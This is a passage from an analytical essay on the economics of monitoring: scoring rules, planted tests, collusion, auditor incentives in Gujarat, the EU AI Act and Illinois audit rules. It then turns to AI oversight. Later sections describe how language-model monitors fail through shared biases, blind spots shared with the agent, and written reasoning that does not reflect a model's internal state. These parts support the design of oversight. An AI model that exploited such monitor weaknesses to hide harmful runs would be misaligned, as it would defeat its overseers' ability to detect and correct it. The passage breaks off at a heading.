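| Mistakes per 100 close calls | Wrongly called in | Wrongly called out | Total |
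|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| After review, if officials' calls had not changed | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| First calls under review | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| After review, with officials' actual calls | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

If all mistakes are equally bad and corrections have no downside, the officials' response makes review worth about 32 per cent more than it was calculated to be with fixed calls. But if wrongly calling a ball in is more than about four times as bad as wrongly calling one out, the response makes review worth less. A tournament could then overpay for Hawk-Eye by assuming that officials would keep making the same mistakes.

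A similar case arose in 2026, when Major League Baseball let players challenge an umpire's ball or strike call and gave an automated system the final decision. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed more than four million pitches from 2015 to 2026. Umpires' calls moved closer to the automated strike zone than earlier trends predicted, but their consistency largely continued its existing trend. After the system overturned a call, umpires temporarily adjusted their calls near the same edge of the zone, but the change did not consistently last into the next game. The league also changed its definition of the zone at the same time, so the challenge system may not explain the whole shift toward the automated zone.

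### When control lowers effort

Deterrence assumes that the watched party would misbehave if it could get away with it. But some people would have behaved well anyway, and they may resent being controlled. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one participant, the principal, benefited from the performance of another, the agent. The principal could set a minimum before the agent chose how much to do.

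Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust. A minimum should still help against a selfish agent, who would otherwise do nothing. The effect on the principals' earnings was mixed. In the working paper, *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), most principals chose not to impose a minimum, and those who trusted their agents got better performance on average.

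Later experiments have produced mixed results. One set of replications largely contradicted the original, finding mostly small hidden costs. But when the researchers paid everyone a flat fee, the hidden costs exceeded the benefits of control. Other experiments suggest that how control comes about also matters, since a minimum that both sides have agreed to often does not reduce effort.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about monitors, because they tested a minimum that restricts what agents can do, not a report of what agents have done. But they show why a purchaser needs to know how the watched party would behave without a monitor. In the deterrence example, every contractor skipped the tests unless the monitor deterred it. If nine contractors in ten would have run the tests anyway, the average loss without the monitor would be 2, and the monitor would be worth at most 1.85.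 The monitor would then make the company worse off if contractors who resented it withdrew voluntary work worth more than that.

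## Getting the monitoring party to look and to report truthfully

The calculations so far have assumed that the signal reaches its user as designed. But the signal often depends on an inspector, who might read an AI agent's logs, sample a factory's smoke or watch a baggage scanner. Looking takes effort, and the inspector may gain more from a false report than from a true one. If the inspector doesn't look, the purchaser has paid for a signal that contains no information.

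### One monitor for many lenders

*Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984) explains banks as a solution to this problem. A bank monitors borrowers for all its depositors, so each depositor doesn't have to, and a bank with many different loans is cheaper to keep honest than a bank with one. *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1996) gives a simplified version with numerical examples.

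A borrower needs $1 million for a project that will return $1.4 million with probability 0.8 and $1 million with probability 0.2. It can borrow $100 from each of 10,000 lenders, who want an expected return of 5 per cent. Only the borrower sees the result, so it would always claim the low return and keep the difference. The lenders can punish the borrower only by liquidating the project, which in this model destroys its whole value.

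Without monitoring, the best contract is a fixed debt, with liquidation if the borrower pays less than the full amount. The lenders get their money only when the project does well, so they have to charge 31.25 per cent interest (0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05). Liquidation wastes $200,000 on average.

A lender who monitored the project could accept $1 million when that was all the borrower had, which would avoid the waste. But monitoring costs each lender $200, twice what each has invested, and if all 10,000 lenders did it they would spend $2 million. They would do better to send one banker, but they cannot see whether she looks at the project, or whether she passes on everything she collects.

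In Diamond's solution, the banker also owes the lenders a fixed debt, and they liquidate the bank if she pays less. This achieves nothing with a single loan, because the bank has to promise its lenders more than $1 million and so fails whenever the project does badly. With two independent loans, the bank can survive one bad result.

| | Direct lending without monitoring | Bank with two loans |
|---|---|---|
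| Interest the borrower pays | 31.25% | 18.875% |
| Interest promised to the lenders | 31.25% | 9.375% |
| Probability of liquidation | 20% | 4% |
| Expected waste from liquidation, per loan | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Banker's profit after monitoring costs, per loan | none | $60,800 |
| Borrower's expected profit | $70,000 | $169,000 |

The banker gains from monitoring only when exactly one of the two projects does badly, which happens 32 per cent of the time. Monitoring both loans costs $400, so the loan rate must be high enough to leave her at least $1,250 in that case (0.32 × $1,250 = $400). At that rate she makes much more when both projects do well. Competition cannot remove this profit, because she would stop monitoring at a lower rate.

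The 1996 article overstates the cost of delegation. It adds the expected waste from a bank failure, $80,000 for both loans, to the banker's profit on one loan, and reports $140,800 per borrower. The waste per borrower is $40,000, so the correct sum is $40,000 + $60,800 = $100,800. With the $200 for monitoring, delegation costs $101,000 per borrower and saves $200,000. The difference, $99,000, equals the borrower's gain.

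As the bank adds independent loans, its average result becomes more predictable. Its chance of failure and the banker's extra profit both approach zero, and the borrower's expected cost of capital falls to 5.02 per cent. Diamond warns that real loans tend to go bad together, which limits this benefit. Other inspectors could also be made to bear the pooled results of many cases, but this could work only if outsiders could verify those results and the inspectors had enough to lose.

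*Delegated Monitoring and Contracting* (Gryglewicz and Mayer, 2018) studies a firm in which both the manager and the monitor may slack. An investor who sets both parties' pay gives the manager stronger incentives than she would if she could monitor him herself, because his extra effort makes it easier to motivate the monitor. If she pays only the monitor and lets it set the manager's pay, the manager's incentives are weaker than if she monitored him herself.

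### Paying for accurate reports

Many inspectors have no stake in the results, but a purchaser can pay them for accuracy. A *scoring rule* is a payment formula that rewards a reported probability according to what turns out to be true. The quadratic version charges the inspector

penalty = k × (reported probability of failure − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and k sets the size of the penalty. If the inspector believes that the probability of failure is b and reports r, the expected penalty is k × [(r − b)² + b(1 − b)]. This is smallest when r equals b, so the inspector does best to report honestly.

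The rule also has to make looking worthwhile. Suppose looking costs the inspector 1 and reveals the truth, and a share p of cases are failures. An inspector who looks pays no penalty. One who doesn't look does best to report p every time, at an expected penalty of k × p(1 − p). The inspector therefore looks only if

k ≥ 1 / [p(1 − p)]

When 20 per cent of cases are failures, k has to be at least 6.25. When 1 per cent are failures, it has to be about 101, because an inspector who always reports a 1 per cent chance of failure is nearly right almost every time. Such an inspector loses about 99 times the cost of an inspection on the one case in 100 that fails, and almost nothing on the others. The penalty won't deter an inspector who cannot pay that much. It may also take a long time to have any effect, since a batch of 100 cases has a 37 per cent chance of containing no failures.

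The scale k has to be larger if looking gives only partial information. Suppose an inspector in the AI agent example has to spend 1 to produce the score that was taken as given in earlier sections, and 20 per cent of runs are harmful. Then k would have to be about 23 instead of 6.25, because the score removes only about a quarter of the penalty that an inspector who never looks would expect.

A scoring rule can also reward information that is useless to the buyer. Suppose k is 6.25 and the inspector discovers a free shortcut, the flag for scores above 0.5 that was worth nothing to the company. Relying on the flag lowers the expected penalty to 0.82, which is less than the cost of 1 for a proper look, so the inspector would use the flag instead. Setting k above 7.6 would make a proper look the better choice of the two, but the company may not know which shortcuts exist.

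Economists call a contract *robust* if it protects the purchaser even when the agent has options she doesn't know about. One way to do this is to make the inspector bear a share of the company's losses, say a quarter. Without a useful report, the company stops every run and expects to lose 8 (in thousands of dollars), of which the inspector bears 2. The flag doesn't change this, but a proper look costs the inspector 1 and removes the whole loss. The inspector will switch to another method only if its share of the remaining loss is below 1, so the total loss cannot exceed 4 whatever method it finds.

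A scoring rule and a share of the losses both require someone to learn the truth eventually. *Obtaining Costly Unverifiable Valuations from a Single Agent* (Segal-Halevi, Alkoby and colleagues, 2019) shows how to pay a single appraiser when the owner can never check the answer. The owner secretly sets a price, and the appraiser states what the object is worth. If the stated value is at least as high as the price, the appraiser must buy the object at that price.

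Suppose a car is worth $20,000 if it is sound and nothing if it isn't, and the two are equally likely. The owner nearly always sets the price at the average value of $10,000. An appraiser who inspects the car buys it only if it is sound, for an expected gain of $5,000. An appraiser who buys without inspecting gains nothing on average. The appraiser will inspect the car if the inspection costs less than $5,000.

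In general the limit is p(1 − p) times the value of a sound car, so rarity causes the same problem as it does with the scoring rule. If only one car in 100 were worthless, the limit would be $198, and the appraiser would no longer find a $200 inspection worthwhile. The method also works only for objects that the appraiser would like to own, which rules out most safety inspections.

### Planted tests

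When failures are rare, the purchaser can add fake ones. With a real failure rate of 1 per cent, she would need to add about 24 fake failures to every 100 real cases. About a fifth of the cases would then be failures, and the penalty scale would fall from 101 back to 6.25. The inspector would have to examine 24 per cent more cases, and someone would have to make the tests convincing. But the purchaser would know the right answer to every test immediately, even for kinds of cases where she would otherwise never learn the truth.

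*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) develops a theory of such tests. It begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to check. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without looking, and a bonus for reporting none has the same problem.

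In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob now has to check the till to find out which report will earn his wage.

The formal model replaces the till with a worker whom the employer sometimes secretly tells to slack off, but the payments work the same way. Suppose checking costs Bob 1 and Ann takes money on a share t of nights. She pays him 1/t for correctly reporting a mismatch and 1/(1 − t) for correctly reporting none. If Bob checks, he expects to earn 2, which leaves 1 after the cost of checking. He also expects to earn 1 if he gives the same answer every night without checking, so he is just willing to check. If Ann takes money on one night in ten, she has to pay 10 for a correctly reported mismatch, rising to 100 if she takes it on one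 night in 100.

Rare tests therefore cause little disruption but require large payments. Rahman proves that if there is no limit on the payments, tests can be as rare as the employer likes. With a limit, the employer has to test more often, and each test causes some disruption, such as the work lost when a worker is told to slack off.

The method also requires that Bob not learn on which nights Ann took the money, and that Ann not be able to lie about it afterwards to avoid paying him. An inspector who looks must also be able to tell misconduct from good conduct. In one of Rahman's examples, a worker can play solitaire in a way that the monitor cannot distinguish from working, so no payment to the monitor can prevent it.

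Real shortages also cause a problem for the simple version, in which Bob earns the same wage for either correct answer. Suppose Ann takes money as a test on 5 per cent of nights, and the cashier makes a mistake on 10 per cent of the others. When Bob finds a mismatch, it is more likely to be a mistake than a test, so he does better by hiding it. Paying him more for finding a test solves this. At 1/t = 20, he reports every mismatch he finds, even though only about a third of them are tests.

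In Rahman's theory, the employer also doesn't need a second inspector to watch the first. If the tests can detect that an inspector has departed from the instructions, payments can discourage the departure. If no test could ever detect it, the inspector's reports are statistically the same as those of an inspector who follows the instructions, so they still expose the worker's misconduct.

Many organisations already use such tests. Rahman cites the US Transportation Security Administration, which projects images of bombs onto baggage screeners' displays and sends people through checkpoints with hidden weapons. Police departments have left wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers hand them in, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk mixes images of known quality into its workers' tasks. These cases show the method is practical, but they don't measure how much it improves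 detection. Frequent tests might also help inspectors who try to pay attention but find it hard because they rarely see a real failure, a problem that higher pay alone may not solve.

### Bribes and threats

Planted tests fail if someone tells the inspector which cases are tests. In Rahman's model, the worker knows when he is told to slack off, so he and the inspector could share this information and both avoid their work. Rahman notes that they might not believe each other, but accepts that with only one worker, a contract cannot stop the inspector from buying the information.

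The monitor and the party it monitors can also make a deal about the report itself, like the compliance office that took bribes to ignore alarms. An inspector can also extort money from people who have done nothing wrong by threatening to accuse them. Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, distinguish these two kinds of corruption. A bribe to hide real misconduct still costs the offender something, so it may deter misconduct a little. But if the compliance office could extract the same payment from the contractor whether or not it ran the safety tests, the contractor would have no reason to run them.

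Angelucci and Russo credit Jean Tirole's 1986 work with starting the economic analysis of hidden deals between supervisors and workers. By their account, Tirole argued that a supervisor is useless if nobody can verify her reports. They show that whether she is useful depends on when she and the worker can make their deal.

In one model, a supervisor and a worker may both see evidence of how hard the worker tried, but the owner cannot check their reports. If the supervisor arrives after the work is finished, she can no longer affect it. She and the worker agree on whichever report pays the two of them the most, whatever the evidence, so the owner learns nothing.

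If the supervisor starts before the work begins, the owner can promise to pay both her and the worker when the project succeeds. The supervisor then wants the worker to try hard. She promises not to extort money from him later, because the prospect of extortion would give him less reason to try. This makes her reports useful to the owner, provided she keeps her promise. If nobody could forge the evidence, it would not matter when she started.

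Angelucci and Russo also find that the owner shouldn't give the supervisor control of the worker's pay. If all the money went to her, she would make whichever report paid most. Gryglewicz and Mayer are more favourable to letting the monitor set pay, especially when incentive problems are severe. But in their model pay depends on the firm's observable output, so a monitor cannot gain by falsifying a report.

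The watched party may threaten to retaliate against anyone likely to report it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study how to fight corruption when such threats are credible. Hiring more inspectors to watch the first may not help. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers a chain of guardians in which each watches another and any two neighbours can bargain away a punishment. He finds that monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. His conclusion is much gloomier than Rahman's, mainly because Rahman's contracts assume that the parties don't collude.

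### What a count of detections can hide

A purchaser who cannot see how hard an inspector looks may judge the inspector by how many offenders it catches. This measure is unreliable because few detections may mean either that strict monitoring has deterred most people or that lax monitoring has missed most offenders (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014, *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*).

For example, suppose 1,000 people could each gain by breaking a rule, with gains spread evenly between zero and $1,000. The fine is $1,000, and people break the rule if their gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught.

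| Chance of detection | People who break the rule | People caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 160 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 |

The inspector catches 160 people whether the chance of detection is 20 or 80 per cent, although four times as many people offend at 20 per cent. If looking harder costs the inspector more and its pay depends only on the number of detections, it will choose 20 per cent. Buechel and Muehlheusser prove that such pay can never induce more than the lowest effort that produces a given number of detections. In this example, the chance of detection therefore cannot exceed 50 per cent, and at least 500 people will break the rule however generous the pay.

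Doubling the fine doesn't lower this minimum. The number of detections would peak at a 25 per cent chance of detection, where the expected fine is the same as before and 500 people still offend. Buechel and Muehlheusser find that more severe expected punishment can even reduce deterrence, because it lowers the highest level of monitoring the purchaser can induce.

An inspector that cares strongly about preventing offences creates the opposite problem. It would choose 80 per cent in the example, and paying it more for each detection would lead it to look less carefully so that there were more offenders to catch.

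Planted tests can show the purchaser whether an inspector catches 20 per cent of real offenders or 80 per cent. The inspector should find about the same share of the tests, as long as they are as hard to find as real offences.

### Auditors paid by the factories they audit

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a reform of auditors' incentives in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire private auditors, who measure emissions during three visits a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so the party being monitored bought the audits that the regulator used.

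To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had independent engineering colleges repeat the measurements at the same factories soon after the auditors' visits. Auditors under the existing system reported that 93 per cent of factories met the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that only 41 per cent did. The auditors put the pollution just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, in 73 per cent of their reports. The colleges found only 19 per cent of factories in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

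Auditors were probably skipping measurements as well as misreporting what they found. Factories that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. For what they were paid, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories and their audits for 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a four-part reform.

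| Part of the reform | How it worked | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers chose each factory's auditor | Factories shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Fixed pay from a central fund | Every auditor received 45,000 rupees per factory in the first year | Pay that depended on a good report or was too low to cover the work |
| Backchecks | Colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning | Invented or altered readings |
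| Pay for accuracy, in the second year only | Auditors received 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the backchecks | Careless or biased readings |

The reform made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the reformed factories, so the difference came from the incentives and not from a better choice of auditors. Some shading continued, as auditors still put 39 per cent of particulate readings at reformed factories just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks.

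About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories, mostly because of less water pollution. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits. The size of the average effect also depends on a few factories with extreme readings. It fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings.

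The factories had reason to care about the reports because the regulator was willing to act on evidence. In the year before the study, it disconnected the water or electricity of about one factory in ten. Honest audits would probably have had much less effect if the regulator had never punished anyone.

Because the reform came as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Some weaker evidence supports two of the parts, pay for accuracy and checks on auditors' reports. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories, interrupting a steady decline. Near the end of the study, the colleges also began checking some factories outside the reform, and auditors there reported more accurately if a factory they audited had recently been checked.

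Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the backchecks. Higher pay alone would also have been a weak incentive. The reform raised auditors' average pay by about 21,000 rupees per factory, but taking the measurements properly cost about 26,000 more than not taking them. Without the backchecks, an auditor could have made more money by taking the higher fee and still inventing the readings.

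## Who buys and who uses the oversight of AI systems

The factories in Gujarat paid for audits that the regulator used. Some AI oversight arrangements have the same weakness, because the monitored party pays for the monitor. In others, the people who would lose most from a missed failure neither buy the monitor nor see its signal.

The table covers the main arrangements. The EU AI Act divides human oversight between the *provider*, which develops an AI system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A 2026 Illinois law requires large AI developers to hire outside auditors. The other rows describe voluntary or informal arrangements.

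| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sees the signal | Who acts | Who is watched | Who loses from a missed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer monitors its own agents | Developer | Developer | Developer | The agents | Developer, customers and the public |
| Human oversight under the EU AI Act | Provider for the design, deployer for the people | Overseers chosen by the deployer | Overseers and deployer | The AI system | Deployer and the people its decisions affect |
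| Annual audit in Illinois | Developer | Auditor, then developer, state and public | Developer and Attorney General | Developer | Mostly the public |
| Outside evaluators admitted by choice | Developer or an outside funder | Evaluators and developer | Developer | Developer | Developer and the public |
| One model monitors another | Developer or deployer | The monitoring model and whoever gets its alerts | A person or an automatic rule | The other model | Developer or deployer, and others |
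| Chain of AI agents | Whoever sets the task | The agent in the middle | The agent in the middle | The agent at the end | Whoever set the task, and others |

The earlier results lead to predictions about each arrangement, but the evidence behind them comes from other settings, such as factories, courts and hospitals.

### A developer that monitors its own agents

A developer that pays for a monitor, reads its scores and decides what to do is close to the single owner assumed in the basic theory. A free score cannot make such a developer worse off on average, but it can make other people worse off if they bear some of the harm.

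Suppose each harmful run that gets through costs outsiders 640 (in thousands of dollars, as before), in addition to the developer's own loss of 160. A needless stop costs outsiders nothing. The table compares two developers that use the score from the running example.

| | Cautious developer | Hurried developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's loss from a needless stop | 10 | 50 |
| Action with no score | Stop | Continue |
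| Value of the score to the developer | 1.6 | 14.2 |
| Outsiders' loss without the score | 0 | 128 |
| Outsiders' loss with the score | 5.1 | 39.5 |
| Value of the score to outsiders | −5.1 | 88.5 |

Without the score, the cautious developer would stop every run. With it, the developer releases some of them, which leaves it 1.6 better off but outsiders 5.1 worse off. The hurried developer would have released every run without the score, so outsiders benefit greatly when it uses the score to stop the worst ones.

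A developer's monitor will probably help the public most if the developer would have run its agents even without it. It may harm the public if the developer treats the monitor as a reason to release agents it would otherwise have held back. An outsider who knows only how accurate the monitor is cannot tell which case applies.

If the cautious developer had to compensate outsiders in full for any harm, it would release only runs that scored below about 0.05. The score would then be worth about 0.4 to the developer and outsiders together, instead of −3.5. This assumes someone can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can pay.

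### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot unexpected behaviour, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

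The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

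These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, just before the original deadline of 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in the regulated products in Annex I. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the same dates for deployers.

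#### One design for many users

A provider has to design the display before it knows every deployer's priorities. In the running example, no single alarm setting worked for both the safety team and the launch team, so if a provider sold them the same alarm, at least one would ignore it. The provider could show both teams the full score, but each would then use its own threshold, which may be far from the one the people affected by the decisions would choose.

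Article 14 may also limit how much a provider can hide. An alarm can steer a user because it leaves out detail, but the article requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output correctly. It doesn't specify whether an alarm without that detail would be enough.

The overseers' power to override the system lets them use what they know, but it also lets them pursue their own aims, as some recruiters and judges probably did. Neither article mentions how the deployer should pay or assess its overseers. If a deployer blames overseers for delays but rarely finds out about the failures they miss, the theory predicts that they will let too many failures through.

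The warning about automation bias could also be wrong for some users. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the correct weight. Telling such people to rely less on the AI would make that error worse. A deployer would need to test its overseers before deciding whether to tell them to rely on the AI more or less.

#### A reason not to look

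The duty to suspend a system depends on what the deployer has reason to believe. It therefore resembles the repair rule in Pozzi and colleagues' model, where an owner may prefer not to learn about a defect.

Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw that would cost the deployer 50 and other people 950. A free test would reveal the flaw, and the deployer would then have to suspend the system at a cost of 100. The deployer expects to lose 2.5 without the test and 5 with it, so it would pay up to 2.5 to avoid the test, even though testing would save other people 47.5 on average.

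Article 26 makes this kind of avoidance harder by requiring deployers to monitor their systems and keep logs. But a deployer can comply with a general duty to monitor and still choose a weak test. Deployers can be expected to look least carefully where they would lose much more from a suspension than from the harm.

#### Two pairs of eyes

For some uses of remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum may be exempt. The second person adds less if the two make the same mistakes.

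Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1 per cent. But if 8 per cent of false matches look so convincing that everyone confirms them, both will confirm slightly more than 8 per cent. The second reviewer removes less than a fifth of the errors, even though the two work separately, as the law requires.

#### Agents that act too often for step-by-step review

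Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that these methods reach a limit with AI agents. Their example is an agent that manages a researcher's email and handles dozens of items an hour. If the researcher approved every action, she would lose the benefit of having an agent. If she looked only at overall patterns, she might notice too late that the agent had repeatedly declined meetings with one of her students.

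They propose that she also set out in advance the reasons, limits and priorities the agent should follow, and the conditions under which it must ask her. Afterwards she reviews what it did and revises these instructions. In the terms of the earlier sections, the user makes much of her choice before the signal arrives, and whoever writes the conditions for asking a human sets the threshold.

Baum and colleagues assume that the deployer normally writes the system's instructions under Article 26, while the provider has to design a system that can follow them. They also allow for providers to supply default instructions. A deployer that keeps the defaults in effect lets the provider choose the threshold. The law does not yet make clear whether a deployer that writes its own instructions might modify the system enough to take on the provider's duties.

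Baum and colleagues hold the deployer responsible if the instructions are inadequate or nobody reviews the results, and the provider responsible if the system cannot represent the instructions or fails to follow them. Both can be fully answerable for the same harm, meaning that each owes the people affected an explanation. But owing an explanation changes the user's threshold only if the user cares about having to give one. Baum and colleagues leave the question of who must pay compensation to other work.

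Their proposal is a philosophical account that they have not tested. They say the record of deployed agents suggests that current systems don't meet the proposal's requirements. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight to be safe, their deployment should wait.

### Audits that the developer pays for

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to companies that develop frontier models (the most advanced AI models) and had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

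The developer must hire its own auditor, so it has a say in who audits it and presumably pays the fee. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions rules on the auditor's access and on reporting and publishing the results. Some information will be exempt from disclosure. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, so people harmed by a developer cannot sue under it.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that developers who pay for their own audits could end up with lenient auditors. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer has committed a serious violation, and that a finding would cost it $2 million in fines and repairs. A strict auditor finds 80 per cent of violations and a lenient one finds 20 per cent. The developer expects to lose $480,000 from the strict auditor's findings and $120,000 from the lenient one's. It would therefore pay up to $360,000 more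 for the lenient auditor.

An auditor can be independent in every other way and still want next year's contract. Auditors chosen by developers are therefore likely to report fewer violations than auditors assigned by the state. This prediction could fail if publication makes a strict audit valuable to developers. In the example, the strict auditor would pass the developer 76 per cent of the time. The developer would prefer the strict auditor if customers ignored a pass from the lenient one and a pass from the strict one added at least $474,000 in profit.

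The fines alone are unlikely to make developers want a thorough audit. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, these are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. If a safeguard cost $5 million a year and leaving it out counted as one violation, the developer would save money by paying the maximum fine, even if the auditor always caught the omission. For developers to want a thorough audit, customers, investors or other regulators would have to care about the findings too.

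The Act also requires developers to write and publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. If auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its framework, a developer that promises more will have more ways to fail. Developers would then have a reason to promise less, and readers would learn little from a clean audit report about how safe the models are.

A government could weaken these incentives by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, as the Gujarat reform did. It could instead approve a list of auditors and give legal protection to the developers they certify. That protection would make a certificate more valuable, which would give developers a stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor on the list. The government would then need to check some audits itself and remove auditors whose certificates proved wrong.

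#### Accords and pledges

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, as are Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to embed outside evaluators. An evaluator who works inside a company could see evidence that an annual auditor would miss. But if only the developer can act on the evaluator's findings, it will weigh its own costs when deciding whether to act. The public's gain then depends on how the developer's threshold for acting changes, as it does when the developer runs the monitor itself.

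The developer can also end a voluntary arrangement. If breaking a pledge would cost it $12 million in lost trust, it has no reason to keep the pledge when a finding would cost it $20 million. Voluntary evaluation should therefore work best for problems that are cheap to fix and worst for those that would delay an important release. An agreement that let evaluators report directly to a regulator would reduce this problem, because the regulator could use the information too, but it would also give the developer a stronger reason to limit what the evaluators could see.

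### When the monitor is itself a model

Developers can use one language model to check another's work, which is much cheaper than having a person read everything. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) cites research showing that models used as judges have systematic biases. They may favour an answer for its position in a list, for its length or because they wrote it. These biases affect a monitor's value in different ways.

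Suppose the monitoring model is biased towards its own outputs and halves every risk score. A company that still stopped runs above 0.2 would in effect be using a threshold of 0.4 on the original scale, and the score would be worth nothing to it. If the company knew about the bias, it could lower its threshold to 0.1 and recover the full value of 1.6. A consistent bias therefore does no damage once the user has measured it and adjusted the threshold. It is harder to correct if its size varies between tasks.

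#### Why shared errors reduce the value of a second model

Errors that two models share are a different problem, because the user cannot correct a score without knowing which runs it misjudges. Suppose the company replaces the score with two monitoring models. Each flags 80 per cent of harmful runs and 20 per cent of sound ones. One in five runs is harmful, and the company loses 10 from stopping a sound run and 160 from missing a harmful one.

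One model is worth nothing to this company. If the model doesn't flag a run, the probability of harm falls to 1/17, exactly the company's break-even point, so releasing the run is no better than stopping it. With two independent models, the probability of harm falls to 1/65 when neither flags the run. The company can then release those runs and stop the rest, which cuts its expected loss from 8 to 4.16 and makes the pair worth 3.84.

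Now suppose the second model repeats the first one's verdict in a share c of cases and judges independently in the others. Each model is as accurate as before, but the value of the pair becomes

VoI = 3.84 × (1 − c)

The pair is worth 1.92 if the second model repeats the first model's verdict half of the time, and no more than one model if it always does. To find out how often this happens, the company would have to compare the two models' verdicts on cases where it knows the right answer, because measuring each model's accuracy separately would not show it.

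A buyer who wrongly assumes that two models are independent may pay too much, and the mistake can also increase its expected loss. Suppose a missed harmful run causes a loss of 400. The company should then stop every run by default, and two independent models would still be worth 1.92. If c is one half, the probability of harm when both models are silent is 4 per cent, and the company should still stop every run. If it assumes the models are independent, it will put the probability at only 1.5 per cent and release those runs. Its expected loss rises from 8 to 11.84, so the free second opinion has a value of −3.84. In this example, a company that makes this mistake is worse off with the pair whenever c is above one sixth.

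#### Blind spots shared with the agent

The monitor can also make the same errors as the agent it watches. If an agent causes harm because it misunderstood an instruction, a monitor running on the same model may misunderstand it too and find nothing wrong with the work.

We can include this in the running example by assuming that some harmful runs get the same scores as sound ones. With 10 per cent of harmful runs hidden in this way, the score's value to the company falls from 1.6 to 0.58 if the company keeps its threshold at 0.2, or to 0.69 if it knows about the problem and lowers the threshold to 0.14. With more than about 16 per cent hidden, a company that kept the old threshold would be better off without the score. With more than 25 per cent hidden, the company should ignore the score, because even a score of zero would not make a run safe enough to release.

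A similar problem arises when a monitor reads an agent's written reasoning, the text a model produces while it works out what to do. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, note that this text does not always match the model's internal state. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable. If harmful runs now more often leave no sign in the text, a low risk score is less reassuring than it was with earlier models. A developer that kept its old threshold could then release too many runs even if the monitor had not changed.

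A company could look for a monitor whose weaknesses differ from the agent's, such as a model from another developer, a simple rule or a person. A less accurate monitor may be worth more than a more accurate one that repeats the agent's mistakes. Guo and colleagues' measure of unused information could help the company compare candidates.

### Two recent theories of delegated AI oversight

Azevedo, an independent researcher, develops a mathematical model to explain how to oversee AI systems that pass work to one another. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind address the same problem with a framework for designing such systems.

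#### Minimal oversight

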